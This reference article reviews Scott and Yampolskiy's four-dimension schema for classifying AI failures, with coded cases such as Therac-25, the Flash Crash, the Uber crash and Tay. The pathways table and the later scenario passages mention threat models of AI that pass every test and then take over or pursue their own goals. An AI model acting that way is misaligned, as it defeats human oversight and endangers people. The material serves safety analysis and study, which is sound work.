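# Scott and Yampolskiy's classification schemas for AI failures

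## What the paper set out to do and what it built on

A classification schema for AI failures is a fixed set of labels for describing how an AI system went wrong, so that people can compare cases and decide how to respond. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) proposed a schema with four dimensions: the consequences of a failure, the degree of human intent behind it, how hard it would have been to prevent, and the stage of the product's life at which it was introduced. Each value on a dimension has a short letter code. They used these codes to tag about forty reported failures, from a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients to a chatbot that began producing racist messages within hours.

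Peter J. Scott was at the Next Wave Institute in the United States. Roman V. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had been collecting and classifying AI failures for about four years. They posted a preprint in July 2019 and published *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* the same year in the journal *Delphi* (volume 2, issue 4, pages 186–199). Both versions state the same two aims in the abstract. The first is to make it simpler to choose a response to a failure by classifying failures systematically. The second is to reduce the number of failures by adding targeted risk assessments to the development process. The paper only partly achieves either aim. Scott and Yampolskiy say in their conclusion that they have not recommended how to handle failures in each category, but hope the schema will make remedies easier to develop.

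### What counts as a failure

The paper takes its definition of failure from *Safeware*, a 1995 book by Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. A system or component fails when it does not, or cannot, perform its expected function for a specified time under specified environmental conditions. A failure is an event, while an error is a static condition that may lead to one. In one of the paper's milder cases, a typo in a video game's code made a computer-controlled opponent much easier to beat than it should have been. The typo was an error that existed whether or not anyone was playing, and the failure happened when the opponent played badly.

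The word "expected" is important here, but Scott and Yampolskiy do not apply it consistently. They count Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre as a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences harmful, even though they grant that it has exactly its intended effect. Leveson's definition does not include such a judgment about harm.

The failures also don't have to involve anything a reader would call AI, because use of the label changes over time. Fewer vendors use it during an "AI winter", when enthusiasm for the field collapses, and many use it in a boom. Techniques also lose the name once they become ordinary. Scott and Yampolskiy quote the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more." They therefore include software failures that are close enough to AI to hint at how AI might fail. Their test is whether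 the software was applying intelligence in even the narrowest sense, where intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

This test is loose enough to include a memory-protection flaw in Intel chips and a digital currency exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died. It's hard to see what goal either system was intelligently pursuing. Including such cases is defensible for a list of ways things can go wrong, but it means nobody can use the collection to work out how often AI fails.

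### Earlier schemes for computer risk and safety

Some of the raw material comes from Peter G. Neumann of the research institute SRI International. As Scott and Yampolskiy reproduce it, the list in Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1995) has ten sources of risk: mistakes in the requirements, flaws in system design, faults in building the hardware, bugs in the software, inadvertent mistakes in use, wilful misuse, equipment malfunction, environmental problems, analysis of concepts and designs, and finally maintenance, upgrades and decommissioning. They found this too broad in some respects and too narrow in others. Hardware was outside their scope, and software needed more elaboration. (The Intel flaw, which they themselves call a hardware design bug, got in anyway.)

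The 2019 schema keeps more of Neumann's list than that verdict suggests. It includes concept, design, implementation, operation and decommissioning as lifecycle stages, and it puts the split between inadvertent mistakes and wilful misuse under agency, its name for human intent. The main improvement is that stage and intent are now separate dimensions. If an employee planted a bug, a coder with a single list has to choose between "software" and "misuse", while a coder using the schema can record both when the fault was introduced and whether it was intentional.

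Neumann and Donn Parker had also published a tree of computer misuse techniques in 1989. Its leftward branches represent misuse, and its rightward branches represent use that may be acceptable until someone takes a leftward branch. Scott and Yampolskiy objected that a single misuse can combine techniques from several classes, which in their view makes the tree a system of descriptors and not a taxonomy. They also objected that "misuse" implies intent, which excludes failures caused by an oversight.

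The objection about intent is fair, but the one about overlap also applies to the 2019 schema, in which a failure can have several codes on the same dimension. For example, the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine get three lifecycle stages. Neumann and Parker's tree was also useful despite its overlap. In *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997) surveyed the earlier work and chose the tree as the basis for their own classification of intrusion techniques, which they built with data from a realistic intrusion experiment.

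Scott and Yampolskiy based their overall structure on the work of Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, who divides the idea of safety into three layers. His slides *Safety-I and Safety-II* (Hollnagel, 2013) define phenomenology as what one can observe, aetiology as its origin or cause, and ontology as its nature, or "what really goes on". Scott and Yampolskiy place consequences under phenomenology, agency under aetiology, preventability under ontology, and lifecycle stage under both phenomenology and ontology.

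Hollnagel's layers are a poor fit because they are for examining a way of thinking about safety, not for sorting individual accidents. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) apply them to Safety-I, their term for the view that safety means having as few things as possible go wrong. The ontology of Safety-I consists of the assumptions that people can understand a system by breaking it into parts and that each part either works or fails. How hard a particular failure would have been to prevent is a different kind of question. If anything, Hollnagel puts preventability with the causes, since his slides list "all accidents are preventable" as part of the belief that adverse outcomes have causes which people can find and treat. Sorting failures in order to fix them is also largely the Safety-I approach, which Hollnagel and colleagues think increasingly falls short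 as systems grow more complex.

Leveson, the other authority, rejects Hollnagel's account. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) writes that his Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. The dispute doesn't undermine the 2019 schema, which takes only a definition from one of them and some headings from the other, but Hollnagel's theory doesn't support the schema either.

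### The pathways matrix

The 2019 paper builds most directly on Yampolskiy's own earlier work, which it modifies and extends. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, Yampolskiy (2015) classified the ways an AI system can become dangerous, using a matrix of two timings (before and after deployment) by four causes. Three of the causes are external: somebody makes the system dangerous on purpose, somebody does so by mistake, or something in its environment does. The fourth is internal, and Yampolskiy labels it "independently", meaning that the system becomes dangerous by modifying itself. The eight cells are lettered a to h.

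| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | a: military robots and cyber weapons; sabotage by a programmer, a tester or even a janitor | b: a hacker flips a sign in the objective of a cancer-curing system, which then tries to maximise cancer cases |
| By mistake | c: bugs in the code; goals out of line with human values | d: the system misinterprets a spoken command |
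| Environment | e: researchers extract an unfriendly AI from an extraterrestrial signal | f: a cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps a system friendly |
| Independently | g: a system that improves itself from a simple "seed" starts to pursue its own goals | h: a superhuman system passes every test for years, then takes over |

Yampolskiy says that a system can pick up dangerous properties both before and after deployment, and that most of the problems could go in several cells of the grid. He put each where he thought it most likely to occur. For self-improving systems, he calls the line between the two stages "very blurry" and suggests splitting cases by whether the system has reached advanced capabilities.

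Yampolskiy's main argument is that the "on purpose" row is the worst. Someone who sets out to build a malevolent AI can include every kind of unsafe component that could otherwise arise by accident, so deliberate design is the hardest danger to defend against. A common objection to AI safety research also does not apply to systems that are dangerous by design, namely that the feared behaviour is a side effect of particular implementations and may never appear. Yampolskiy thinks little could stop such systems once AI is widespread, and he doubts the proposal that an early benevolent superintelligence might prevent them.

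The argument is decent as a claim about the maximum harm, since a competent and malicious designer can do at least as much damage as a careless one. But Yampolskiy doesn't say how often each pathway occurs, and if mistakes are far more common than malice, they could still account for most of the expected harm.

### The timeline of failures

Yampolskiy next turned from possible dangers to reported ones. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, which he posted in October 2016, has a timeline of 16 failures from 1959 to 2016. It starts with the General Problem Solver, an early program that failed to solve real-world problems, and ends with a Twitter chatbot that became abusive. He included only failures of the intelligence a system was supposed to show, and only the first occurrence of each kind. He left out hacking and all other intentional causes, even though he had just argued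 that intentional cases matter most.

Yampolskiy generalised from the list that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. For example, joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny, and employee-screening software will hire low performers. This is a reasonable warning against trusting any system completely, but it is almost empty as a prediction because it specifies neither a time nor conditions, both of which Leveson's definition requires. It therefore can't help anyone choose between two systems or decide where to look for trouble first.

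Yampolskiy also saw an exponential trend in the timeline, and the dates don't support one. Ten of the 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016, so the running total went from 6 to 16 in about two years, which means doubling roughly every 17 months. Run that rate backwards and the first failure should have turned up around 2011, not in 1959. Run it forwards and the list should have had about ninety entries by July 2020. In that month Yampolskiy printed a version of it for a general audience, in Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020). It had 20 entries, none later than 2016, and he still described the trend as exponential. (Probably nobody had tried to bring the list up to date, so this isn't evidence that failures levelled off. It does suggest that the claim never rested on much counting.)

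The cluster of cases at the end of the list can be explained by how Yampolskiy found them. He picked them by hand and thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for examples, and people asked for examples in 2016 would mostly think of recent news. Older records existed, such as Neumann's (1983) *Computer Disasters*, which listed computer problems from back issues of a software engineering newsletter. Most of those problems, though, would presumably not have met Yampolskiy's requirement that they be failures of intelligence. The first-occurrence rule is also open to interpretation. The 2020 version lists software that tagged black people as gorillas, a racist recidivism predictor and a beauty-contest judge that marked down dark-skinned contestants as three separate firsts. Yampolskiy concedes there that the list "could grow almost infinitely" depending on what one includes.

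AI failures may well have been multiplying in those years, if only because people were using many more AI systems. But a hand-picked timeline with no count of the systems in use can't show this, or whether the average system was becoming more or less reliable. The claim that failures were also growing more serious has even less support, because the timeline doesn't measure severity. Its 1983 entry, a false warning of nuclear attack, is more serious than one of its 2016 entries, a lost game of Go.

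Yampolskiy continued this work in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (2018), published in the journal *Foresight* online in November 2018 and in the March 2019 issue (volume 21, issue 1, pages 138–152). He describes the article as a first attempt to assemble a public data set of AI failures. According to the 2019 paper, the timeline now had several dozen failures. One of them, an Amazon Alexa speaker that played music so loudly in 2017 that the police came, is also in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents that opened in 2020. Yampolskiy again predicts that failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious. He also repeats his reason for caring about small failures, which is that today's narrow systems do moderate damage when they fail, but a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

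### What changed in 2019

Scott and Yampolskiy repeat the exponential claim in passing but drop the chronology, since nearly all of their cases fall between 2016 and 2019 and a timeline would have revealed little. The bigger change is that they include malicious cases, as well as the ordinary bugs and design mistakes that Yampolskiy had tried to keep out of the timeline. The malicious cases include hackers who made hire scooters display obscene messages and people who collected Domino's loyalty points with pictures of fake pizza. The 2019 schema also has six lifecycle stages instead of the pathways matrix's two timings.

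The 2019 schema dropped the "independently" column (a row in the table above) and "environment". It defines agency as the degree of *human* intentionality in a failure, with four levels: accidental, negligent, intentional and malicious. It has no level for causes inside the AI itself. This changed how similar failures were classified. In 2015 Yampolskiy put the swearing of IBM's Watson, which had learned from bad data, in cell h, as something a system does independently after deployment. In 2019 he and Scott classified the failure of Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot that learned racism from Twitter users, as an accident introduced at the concept or design stage.

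For Tay this is arguably an improvement, because it points to decisions that Microsoft could have made differently. It works less well for systems that find strategies nobody gave them. The 2019 paper describes a student project in which an evolved program won five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board by requesting moves so far away that its opponents' software crashed. Scott and Yampolskiy write that genetic algorithms of this sort "check every category of failure classification", and they don't assign the program any codes.

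## How to code a failure on the four dimensions

To code a failure with the 2019 schema, a coder takes the four dimensions in turn and chooses at least one code on each. The first letter of a code gives the dimension: C for consequences, A for agency, P for preventability or L for lifecycle stage. For example, PayPal's virtual assistant replied "Great!" when someone told it "I got scammed", and Scott and Yampolskiy coded this as CIE, AA, PS, LE. That means an emotional consequence for an individual, accidental, preventable with some difficulty, and dating from the development stage. (These and the other codes are those of the July 2019 preprint.)

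### Step 1: consequences

The coder asks what kind of effect the failure had and on whom. The letter after the initial C gives the scale: I for individuals, C for corporations, or Y for communities. A corporation is a legal structure for doing business, whatever its size, and a community is a group that people organise for any other purpose, from a family to a nation. The last letter gives the type of effect.

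| Code | Consequence | A case with this code |
|---|---|---|
| CIP | Physical, individuals | A robot in a car plant grabbed a worker and crushed him |
| CIM | Mental, individuals | A neural network labelled sheep in pictures that had none |
| CIE | Emotional, individuals | PayPal's assistant replied "Great!" to a scam victim |
| CIF | Financial, individuals | Traffic cameras in New Orleans ticketed parked cars for speeding |
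| CCF | Financial, corporations | Hackers rode hire scooters without paying |
| CCC | Cultural, corporations | Starbucks scheduling software gave staff erratic shifts |
| CYF | Financial, communities | Exaggerated claims for a robot called Sophia threatened the AI field's reputation |
| CYS | Social, communities | Microsoft's Tay chatbot turned racist |
| CYC | Cultural, communities | The Welsh text on a printed sign turned out to be an out-of-office message |

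Physical consequences range from inconvenience to death. Mental consequences are changes in beliefs or other mental states, and the behaviour that follows from them. The paper's example is fake news. Emotional consequences include depression after an incident and the effect on people when AI takes over a role they had assumed was safe. Social and cultural consequences are easy to confuse. A social consequence changes how organisations or systems of people behave, while a cultural one changes their values, norms, language, assumptions or habits.

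Six types of consequence at three scales would make 18 combinations, but only nine have a code. Most of the gaps make sense; for example, a company can't be physically injured. The missing code for social consequences to corporations is harder to explain, because a firm is an organisation of people and a failure can change how it behaves. The closest available code is CCC.

Scale is probably the easiest part of this step to get wrong, because Scott and Yampolskiy use it for the type of group at which the failure's action "was aimed", not the number of people affected. They say that "individuals" can range from one person to every member of the human race, so an AI system that injured everybody on Earth would still get CIP, as long as it injured them as individuals. A failure that drained one family's shared savings could get CYF.

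The codes don't record severity either. Apple's Siri once responded to "Call me an ambulance" by addressing the user as "ambulance" from then on, and this failure is coded CIP, the same as the death in the car plant. A consequence doesn't have to be bad. The 2013 film *Her*, in which virtual assistants have intimate relationships with many people and mostly change them for the better, is coded CIE.

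### Step 2: agency

To code agency, the coder first asks whether somebody caused the failure deliberately. If so, the failure is malicious (AM) if they wanted to do harm and intentional (AI) if they didn't. If not, it is negligent (AN) if anyone could reasonably have foreseen it and accidental (AA) otherwise.

The 2019 schema defines "accident" more narrowly than engineers do. For Leveson, an accident is undesired and unplanned but "not necessarily unexpected", so an ordinary car crash qualifies. Under the schema, most car crashes would be negligent, since everyone knows that they happen and what tends to cause them. Scott and Yampolskiy departed from the engineering definition to draw a more useful distinction, and they add that their terms are unrelated to the legal ones.

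The code for a deliberate failure depends on what the person intended, not on the outcome. A failure is malicious if somebody set out to do harm, even if a different harm resulted. It is intentional if somebody caused it on purpose but without malice, perhaps expecting a milder effect. Uber staff once displayed customers' names and locations on a screen at a launch party, which the paper codes as intentional (AI).

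A negligent failure is one that people could have foreseen but didn't, and an intentional failure is one that they deliberately caused. Neither definition covers a company that sees a risk clearly, doesn't want the harm, and goes ahead anyway. Negligent is the nearest fit, though it understates how aware the company was.

### Step 3: preventability

The four levels of preventability are trivially preventable (PT), preventable with some difficulty (PS), preventable with great difficulty (PD) and unpreventable (PU). Scott and Yampolskiy give no test for telling them apart, and they don't say whose effort counts or whether hindsight is allowed. A sensible working approach is to ask what the people in charge would have had to do differently, given what they could have known at the time.

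Preventability is independent of agency, so a failure can be both accidental and trivially preventable. Scott and Yampolskiy code the typo that weakened a video game's opponents this way (AA, PT). A routine check could have caught it, even though nobody could have predicted that particular typo. They code fake videos made for blackmail as malicious and unpreventable (AM, PU), and also mention forecasts that some failures of a superintelligence would be unpreventable.

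### Step 4: lifecycle stage

The last code records the stage at which the failure was introduced, which may be long before anyone noticed it. The paper cites a rule of thumb that the cost of fixing an error grows tenfold with each stage. If that were literally true, a mistake made at the concept stage would cost 10,000 times as much to fix once the product was in operation, four stages later.

Scott and Yampolskiy explain only the two stages they added to the usual list, concept and decommissioning. The questions for the other four stages follow the ordinary meaning of their names.

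| Code | Stage | Question for the coder | A case with this code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC | Concept | Was it a good idea to do this in the first place? | China's social credit system bans people with poor scores from flights and hotels |
| LD | Design | Did the plan for the system have a flaw? | An industrial robot came up behind an operator without warning and killed him |
| LE | Development | Did the fault get in while people were building the system? | A Chinese camera system took a woman's photo on a bus for a jaywalker |
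| LT | Testing | Did testing go wrong, or miss something it should have caught? | An Amazon warehouse robot punctured a container of bear spray |
| LO | Operation | Did the fault lie in how people ran or used the system? | Essay-marking software in Chinese schools gave some good writing poor marks |
| LG | Decommissioning | Did getting rid of the product cause the problem? | None |

The testing code, LT, doesn't quite fit the rule about where a failure was introduced. The bear spray robot was at work in a warehouse, and testers probably didn't create the fault. LT seems to mean in this case that testers should have found it. But that is true of many faults that reach users, so a coder who reads LT this way could add it to almost any failure. It's better to use LT only when there is some evidence about the testing.

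One code from each dimension gives 9 × 4 × 4 × 6 = 864 possible combinations. Allowing several codes on every dimension except preventability, where the paper never gives a case more than one, raises the number to about 1.9 million. Two failures will therefore rarely match exactly, so it makes more sense to compare them one dimension at a time.

### Therac-25: CIP, AN, PS, LD, LE, LO

The consequence code for the Therac-25 overdoses of the 1980s is easy to assign, because the machine physically injured individuals. AN means the people responsible didn't foresee the overdoses but could have, and PS means they could have prevented them with some difficulty.

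The three lifecycle codes mean that things went wrong in design, development and operation. Scott and Yampolskiy don't say what went wrong at each stage, but the machine's history suggests an answer. The designers relied on software for safety checks that earlier models had made with hardware. The programmers left timing bugs in that software. Hospitals then kept treating patients with the machines after the first overdoses, partly because the manufacturer didn't believe the machine could be at fault.

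Several stage codes are better than one here, because a coder limited to one would leave out two of the three points where the overdoses could have been stopped. The drawback is that a single PS has to cover all three, even though putting back a hardware check and finding a rare timing bug are not equally difficult.

### The 2010 Flash Crash: CIF, CCF, AA, AM, PD, LD, LT

On 6 May 2010 US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes, with the Dow Jones Industrial Average falling by about 9%. Scott and Yampolskiy attribute this to trading algorithms that were not ready for large volumes of strategically placed trades, which they describe as "computer-mediated malice".

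Most of the codes follow from that account. Individuals and companies lost money (CIF, CCF). Of the two agency codes, AA refers to the people whose algorithms couldn't cope, and AM to those who placed the malicious trades. LD and LT mean that the weakness was in how people designed and tested the algorithms. The paper doesn't explicitly justify PD, but it notes that remedial measures failed to prevent more flash crashes in 2015.

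US regulators focused on a different trade, one made without malice. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC's) *Remarks, Swap Execution Facility Conference* describes how a large trader set out to hedge about $4.1 billion of shares by selling 75,000 futures contracts. The trader and its broker chose to use an algorithm instead of human traders, give it the whole order at once, and let it ignore price and time.

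The algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, according to The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. It therefore sold faster whenever trading increased, even when collapsing prices caused the increase. The mutual fund behind the sale had made a similar one within the previous 12 months, but with limits on price and time and some manual trading. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took five hours, or about 250 a minute. On 6 May the fund sold roughly 35,000 in under 14 minutes, about ten times as fast.

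If the sale is part of the failure, the paper's codes look incomplete. The fund had sold more carefully before, so "negligent" seems fairer than "accidental" for its part. There is also a good case for adding LO, since the decision to ignore price was about how to use the algorithm that day. PD is hard to defend for the sale itself, which the fund could have slowed by using its earlier settings, but is much more plausible for the market's general vulnerability to such cascades.

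Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". He pointed to bad economic news from Europe, high volatility and a shortage of buyers, and then to the sale and the arbitrage traders who spread the disruption to other markets. The schema can list several causes but can't link them. The string AA, AM, PD, LD, LT doesn't show which agency code belongs with which stage, or whose failure was hard to prevent. When the parts of a case differ this much, it's probably better to code them as separate failures.

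### The 2018 Uber crash: CIP, AN, PS, LT

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo with an experimental automated driving system, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Scott and Yampolskiy relied on Ars Technica's *Software bug led to death in Uber's self-driving crash* (2018), which repeated another outlet's report based on two anonymous sources. In that account, the sensors detected Herzberg, but the software classified her as a "false positive", an object it could safely ignore. Uber had tuned the software to be less cautious because a car that brakes for every plastic bag gives a jerky ride. The codes are reasonable on this evidence, and LT presumably refers to bad tuning that Uber should have corrected during testing.

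The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, adopted its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019, four months after the preprint. The report gives a different account of the software. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and kept tracking her, but it never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it changed the label it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it could not predict her path correctly. Its design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

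The system detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, a pause Uber had built in because of concerns about false alarms, so the press report was partly right about the motive. By then the system could not avoid a collision within its braking limit, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact. It instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

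Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. KQED had reported the disabled braking well before the preprint, in a story on the NTSB's preliminary report.

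But the NTSB identified the human operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing where she did and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

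The recoding that follows is this reference's own. Neither the NTSB nor Scott and Yampolskiy made it.

The consequence stays CIP, without CCF, because the failure itself harmed Herzberg, while Uber's losses came from the response to her death. Uber stopped road testing for nine months and closed its Tempe operation, and one could add CCF for those losses, since the paper assigns CCF to a Tesla crash.

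Agency is still AN, and the evidence for it is much stronger. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators regularly met jaywalkers, and its training used motorised dummies to simulate pedestrians. The company clearly foresaw people crossing in the wrong place, so the case is close to the line between negligent and intentional. AN still seems right because there is no sign that Uber foresaw its software and its operator failing together. The operator chose to look at her phone and Uber chose to disable the Volvo's braking, but neither choice makes the crash intentional, because nobody caused it deliberately.

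Preventability is the hardest dimension to code, but PS fits better than PT. The NTSB notes that people are very bad at monitoring automation that seldom fails, so telling operators to pay attention is not a trivial fix. The technical fixes also took real work. Uber had to change its radar frequencies and work out with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority. By September 2018 it had software that, in its own simulation, braked more than four seconds before the original impact. A coder who judges by the easiest measure that might have worked could still defend PT, because the operator only had to watch the road. Uber already had cameras pointing at its operators, though supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, and until about five months before the crash it had also put a second person in each car.

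The lifecycle stage changes from LT (testing) alone to both LD (design) and LT. *Ars Technica* blamed a software bug in its headline, which would suggest development (LE), but the NTSB found that the system handled the emergency as Uber had designed it to. The discarded tracking history, the missing allowance for jaywalkers and the one-second delay were all design decisions. LT still applies, but now because Uber ran its road tests badly. Some coders might prefer LO for the operator's distraction, but the product was still in testing and supervising it was part of the test.

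The new string is CIP, AN, PS, LD, LT. The investigation replaced most of the original story but added only one code, and none of the five codes shows that the operator was watching television.

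## Where coding goes wrong and how to check it

Scott and Yampolskiy coded 43 reported cases, counting a string of codes shared by several similar systems as one case. They don't give totals, so the count below, which groups cases by each combination of agency and preventability, is this reference's own.

| Agency | Trivial (PT) | Some difficulty (PS) | Great difficulty (PD) | Unpreventable (PU) | Cases |
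|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental (AA) | 1 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 19 |
| Negligent (AN) | 3 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Intentional (AI) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Malicious (AM) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cases | 8 | 21 | 12 | 2 | 43 |

The Flash Crash has two agency codes, so it appears in two rows. By lifecycle stage, the counts are concept 6, design 15, development 12, testing 9, operation 9 and decommissioning 0. Seven cases have more than one stage.

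The table is useful for finding the judgments that matter most, though it can't show how often AI fails. Thirty-four of the 43 cases are coded as accidental or negligent, and the choice between those two codes depends only on foreseeability. Thirty-three are coded as preventable with "some" or "great" difficulty, and the paper gives coders no test for telling those two levels apart. A coder who draws either line in a slightly different place could change a large share of the codes.

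### Missing severity

The consequence codes don't record severity, so Siri's "ambulance" mistake and the Therac-25 overdoses are both CIP. The rest of the string doesn't separate minor cases from fatal ones either. The warehouse robot that punctured a container of bear spray and the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg have identical strings in the paper (CIP, AN, PS, LT). The number of consequence codes also doesn't show severity, since a Roomba that spread dog mess all over a house has two (CIP and CIF) and Therac-25 has one.

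The Siri code also confuses possible harm with actual harm, since it presumably refers to what could have happened to a user who really needed an ambulance. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, built a harm taxonomy for the AI Incident Database that separates the two, as Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

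An easy fix is to record a severity score next to the consequence code. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm. A severity score would distinguish the bear spray incident from the Uber crash, although coders will often disagree about the exact score.

### Was Tay an accident?

The code AA for Microsoft's Tay means that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what Twitter users would teach it. Microsoft's own account was less clear-cut. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had "prepared for many types of abuses of the system" but had made a "critical oversight for this specific attack".

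Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argued in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017) that this is no excuse. Software that keeps learning from the public is always open to this kind of manipulation, so its developers should expect behaviour they can't predict in detail. They also thought Microsoft should have had people monitoring Tay closely, at least for the first 24 hours. The three had written in 2008 that people who deploy such systems can't escape responsibility by saying they didn't know what the systems would do.

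Their argument goes too far if taken literally, because some surprise is always to be expected from learning software, so the accidental code would never apply to it. But for Tay, AN still seems better than AA. Microsoft knew that people would try to abuse the chatbot, which is why it had built filters and run stress tests. The 2008 warning can't be hindsight, because it came eight years before the launch. The best defence of AA is that a company that tests seriously and misses one attack is unlucky rather than careless. That is reasonable enough that two careful coders could choose different codes.

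Scott and Yampolskiy are inconsistent about foreseeability, so the paper's other codes don't settle the matter. They code image software that tagged black people as gorillas as negligent, but biased hiring and recidivism software as accidental, even though they say that AI bias often comes from inadequate exposure to diversity. They also give the Flash Crash the code for malice (AM) because of the traders who set it off. By the same logic, Tay should have AM as well, because users set out to corrupt it.

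Coders who know that a failure occurred tend to judge it foreseeable. The best protection is to judge foreseeability only from evidence that predates the failure, such as published warnings, test plans and similar earlier incidents.

### The typo and the independence claim

The video game typo (AA, PT), from *Aliens: Colonial Marines* (2013), is the paper's clearest example of agency and preventability varying independently. PC Gamer's *All this time, Aliens* reports that a modder found five years later that one wrong letter in a settings file might explain why the aliens behaved so stupidly.

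But AA and PT fit together here only because AA describes this particular typo and PT describes typos in general. If the coder describes the fault as "a typo in a settings file" for both dimensions, it is both foreseeable and trivially preventable, and the codes should be AN, PT. Coders disagree about Tay for the same reason, since the specific attack was hard to foresee but it was not hard to foresee that users would try to make Tay say offensive things. It therefore helps to write a one-sentence description of the failure before choosing any codes, and to use that description for every dimension.

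(The typo's stage code is doubtful too. Scott and Yampolskiy chose testing, LT, but somebody presumably typed the wrong letter during development.)

In practice the two dimensions are also correlated. Four of the six intentional cases are trivially preventable (PT), compared with one of the 19 accidental ones. This doesn't contradict the claim of independence, which is about definitions, but it suggests that PT means something different for deliberate acts.

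### Systems that worked as intended

The software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre is coded CYS, AI, PT, LC. Here, "trivially preventable" seems to mean that the censors could have decided not to censor. The same goes for China's social credit system, software that monitors workers' moods and children's attention, and Uber's display of customers' locations at a party. These four cases make up half of the paper's trivially preventable failures. Someone looking for easy fixes would learn little from them, because no check was missing and the people in charge wanted the result.

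Counting the censorship as a failure because outsiders object to it makes the classification depend on who is observing. It also produces an odd result if the software breaks down. If the filter let through a post about the massacre, that would be a failure under Leveson's definition, because the filter would not have done what its operators expected, yet many of the same outsiders would be glad.

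The agency code can also be inconsistent in these cases. Scott and Yampolskiy code the essay-marking software in Chinese schools as intentional, though probably nobody wanted good writing to get poor marks. They give the code "negligent" to a model that graded New York teachers more or less at random. The two cases are similar enough that they should have the same code. The intentional code seems to describe the decision to use the software in schools rather than the bad marks.

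It would be better to list harmful systems that work as planned separately and state who objects to them and why. Doing so wouldn't make the harm less important. The AI Incident Database includes many such cases, such as deepfakes, and Paeth and colleagues say a taxonomy of technical failure causes need not cover them.

### Failures that have not happened

To support their forecast of unpreventable superintelligence failures, Scott and Yampolskiy quote a sentence from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In it, Bostrom expresses "grave concern" about a machine gaining a decisive strategic advantage, but he doesn't say that nobody could prevent it. Scott and Yampolskiy don't code any such case as PU. The four fictional scenarios they coded are all PD: the *Terminator* series, the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the film *Her*, and a video in which a superintelligence alters people's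 brains to enforce copyright.

Scott and Yampolskiy call only two failures unpreventable, fake videos made for blackmail and exaggerated claims about the robot Sophia. They therefore rate hype about a robot as harder to prevent than the machine's war on humanity in *Terminator*. PD could be right for *Terminator*, since people in the story chose to build the machine and could have refused. But the people who exaggerated Sophia's abilities could also have refrained, with much less effort.

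The schema has no code for a machine's own intentions, which makes *Terminator* hard to code. The machine becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity, and Scott and Yampolskiy code the agency as negligent (AN) and intentional (AI). The schema defines agency as *human* intent, so AN presumably refers to the builders, but it is less clear what AI refers to. If it also describes the builders, then they caused the failure deliberately, which isn't what happens in the story. If it describes the machine, Scott and Yampolskiy have broken their own definition, and malicious would be a better fit for a machine that sets out to kill everyone. A coder of such a scenario should code only the human decisions and describe the machine's behaviour in words.

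The paper has a separate chart for future failures. It places five scenarios by severity and by the number of people affected, which are the two things that the consequence codes leave out. In the order in which Scott and Yampolskiy expect them, the scenarios are:

- autonomous weapons
- people losing their jobs to automation
- control failures, where AI is so complex and powerful that bugs cause catastrophes
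- "conscious" AIs
- machines that copy themselves from raw materials

The fourth scenario covers systems that imitate consciousness so well that treating them as conscious works better than ordinary computer science does. It doesn't require real consciousness. Scott and Yampolskiy say this scenario will have arrived when a field of "AI psychiatry" exists. They define it as a type of control failure, so it overlaps with the third scenario. Unemployment, however, might come from AI that works perfectly.

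Scott and Yampolskiy say the chart is "not to scale" and its positions are qualitative judgments meant to provoke and inform planning. They did not measure severity or the number affected, and they do not give the scenarios codes or dates. The chart may be fine as a prompt for discussion, but it is not suitable for calculating or comparing risks.

### How much do coders agree?

Scott and Yampolskiy admit an "unavoidable degree of subjective variability" in the agency and preventability codes. They report no test of agreement, so the size of that variability is unknown. They also don't say whether they each coded the cases separately.

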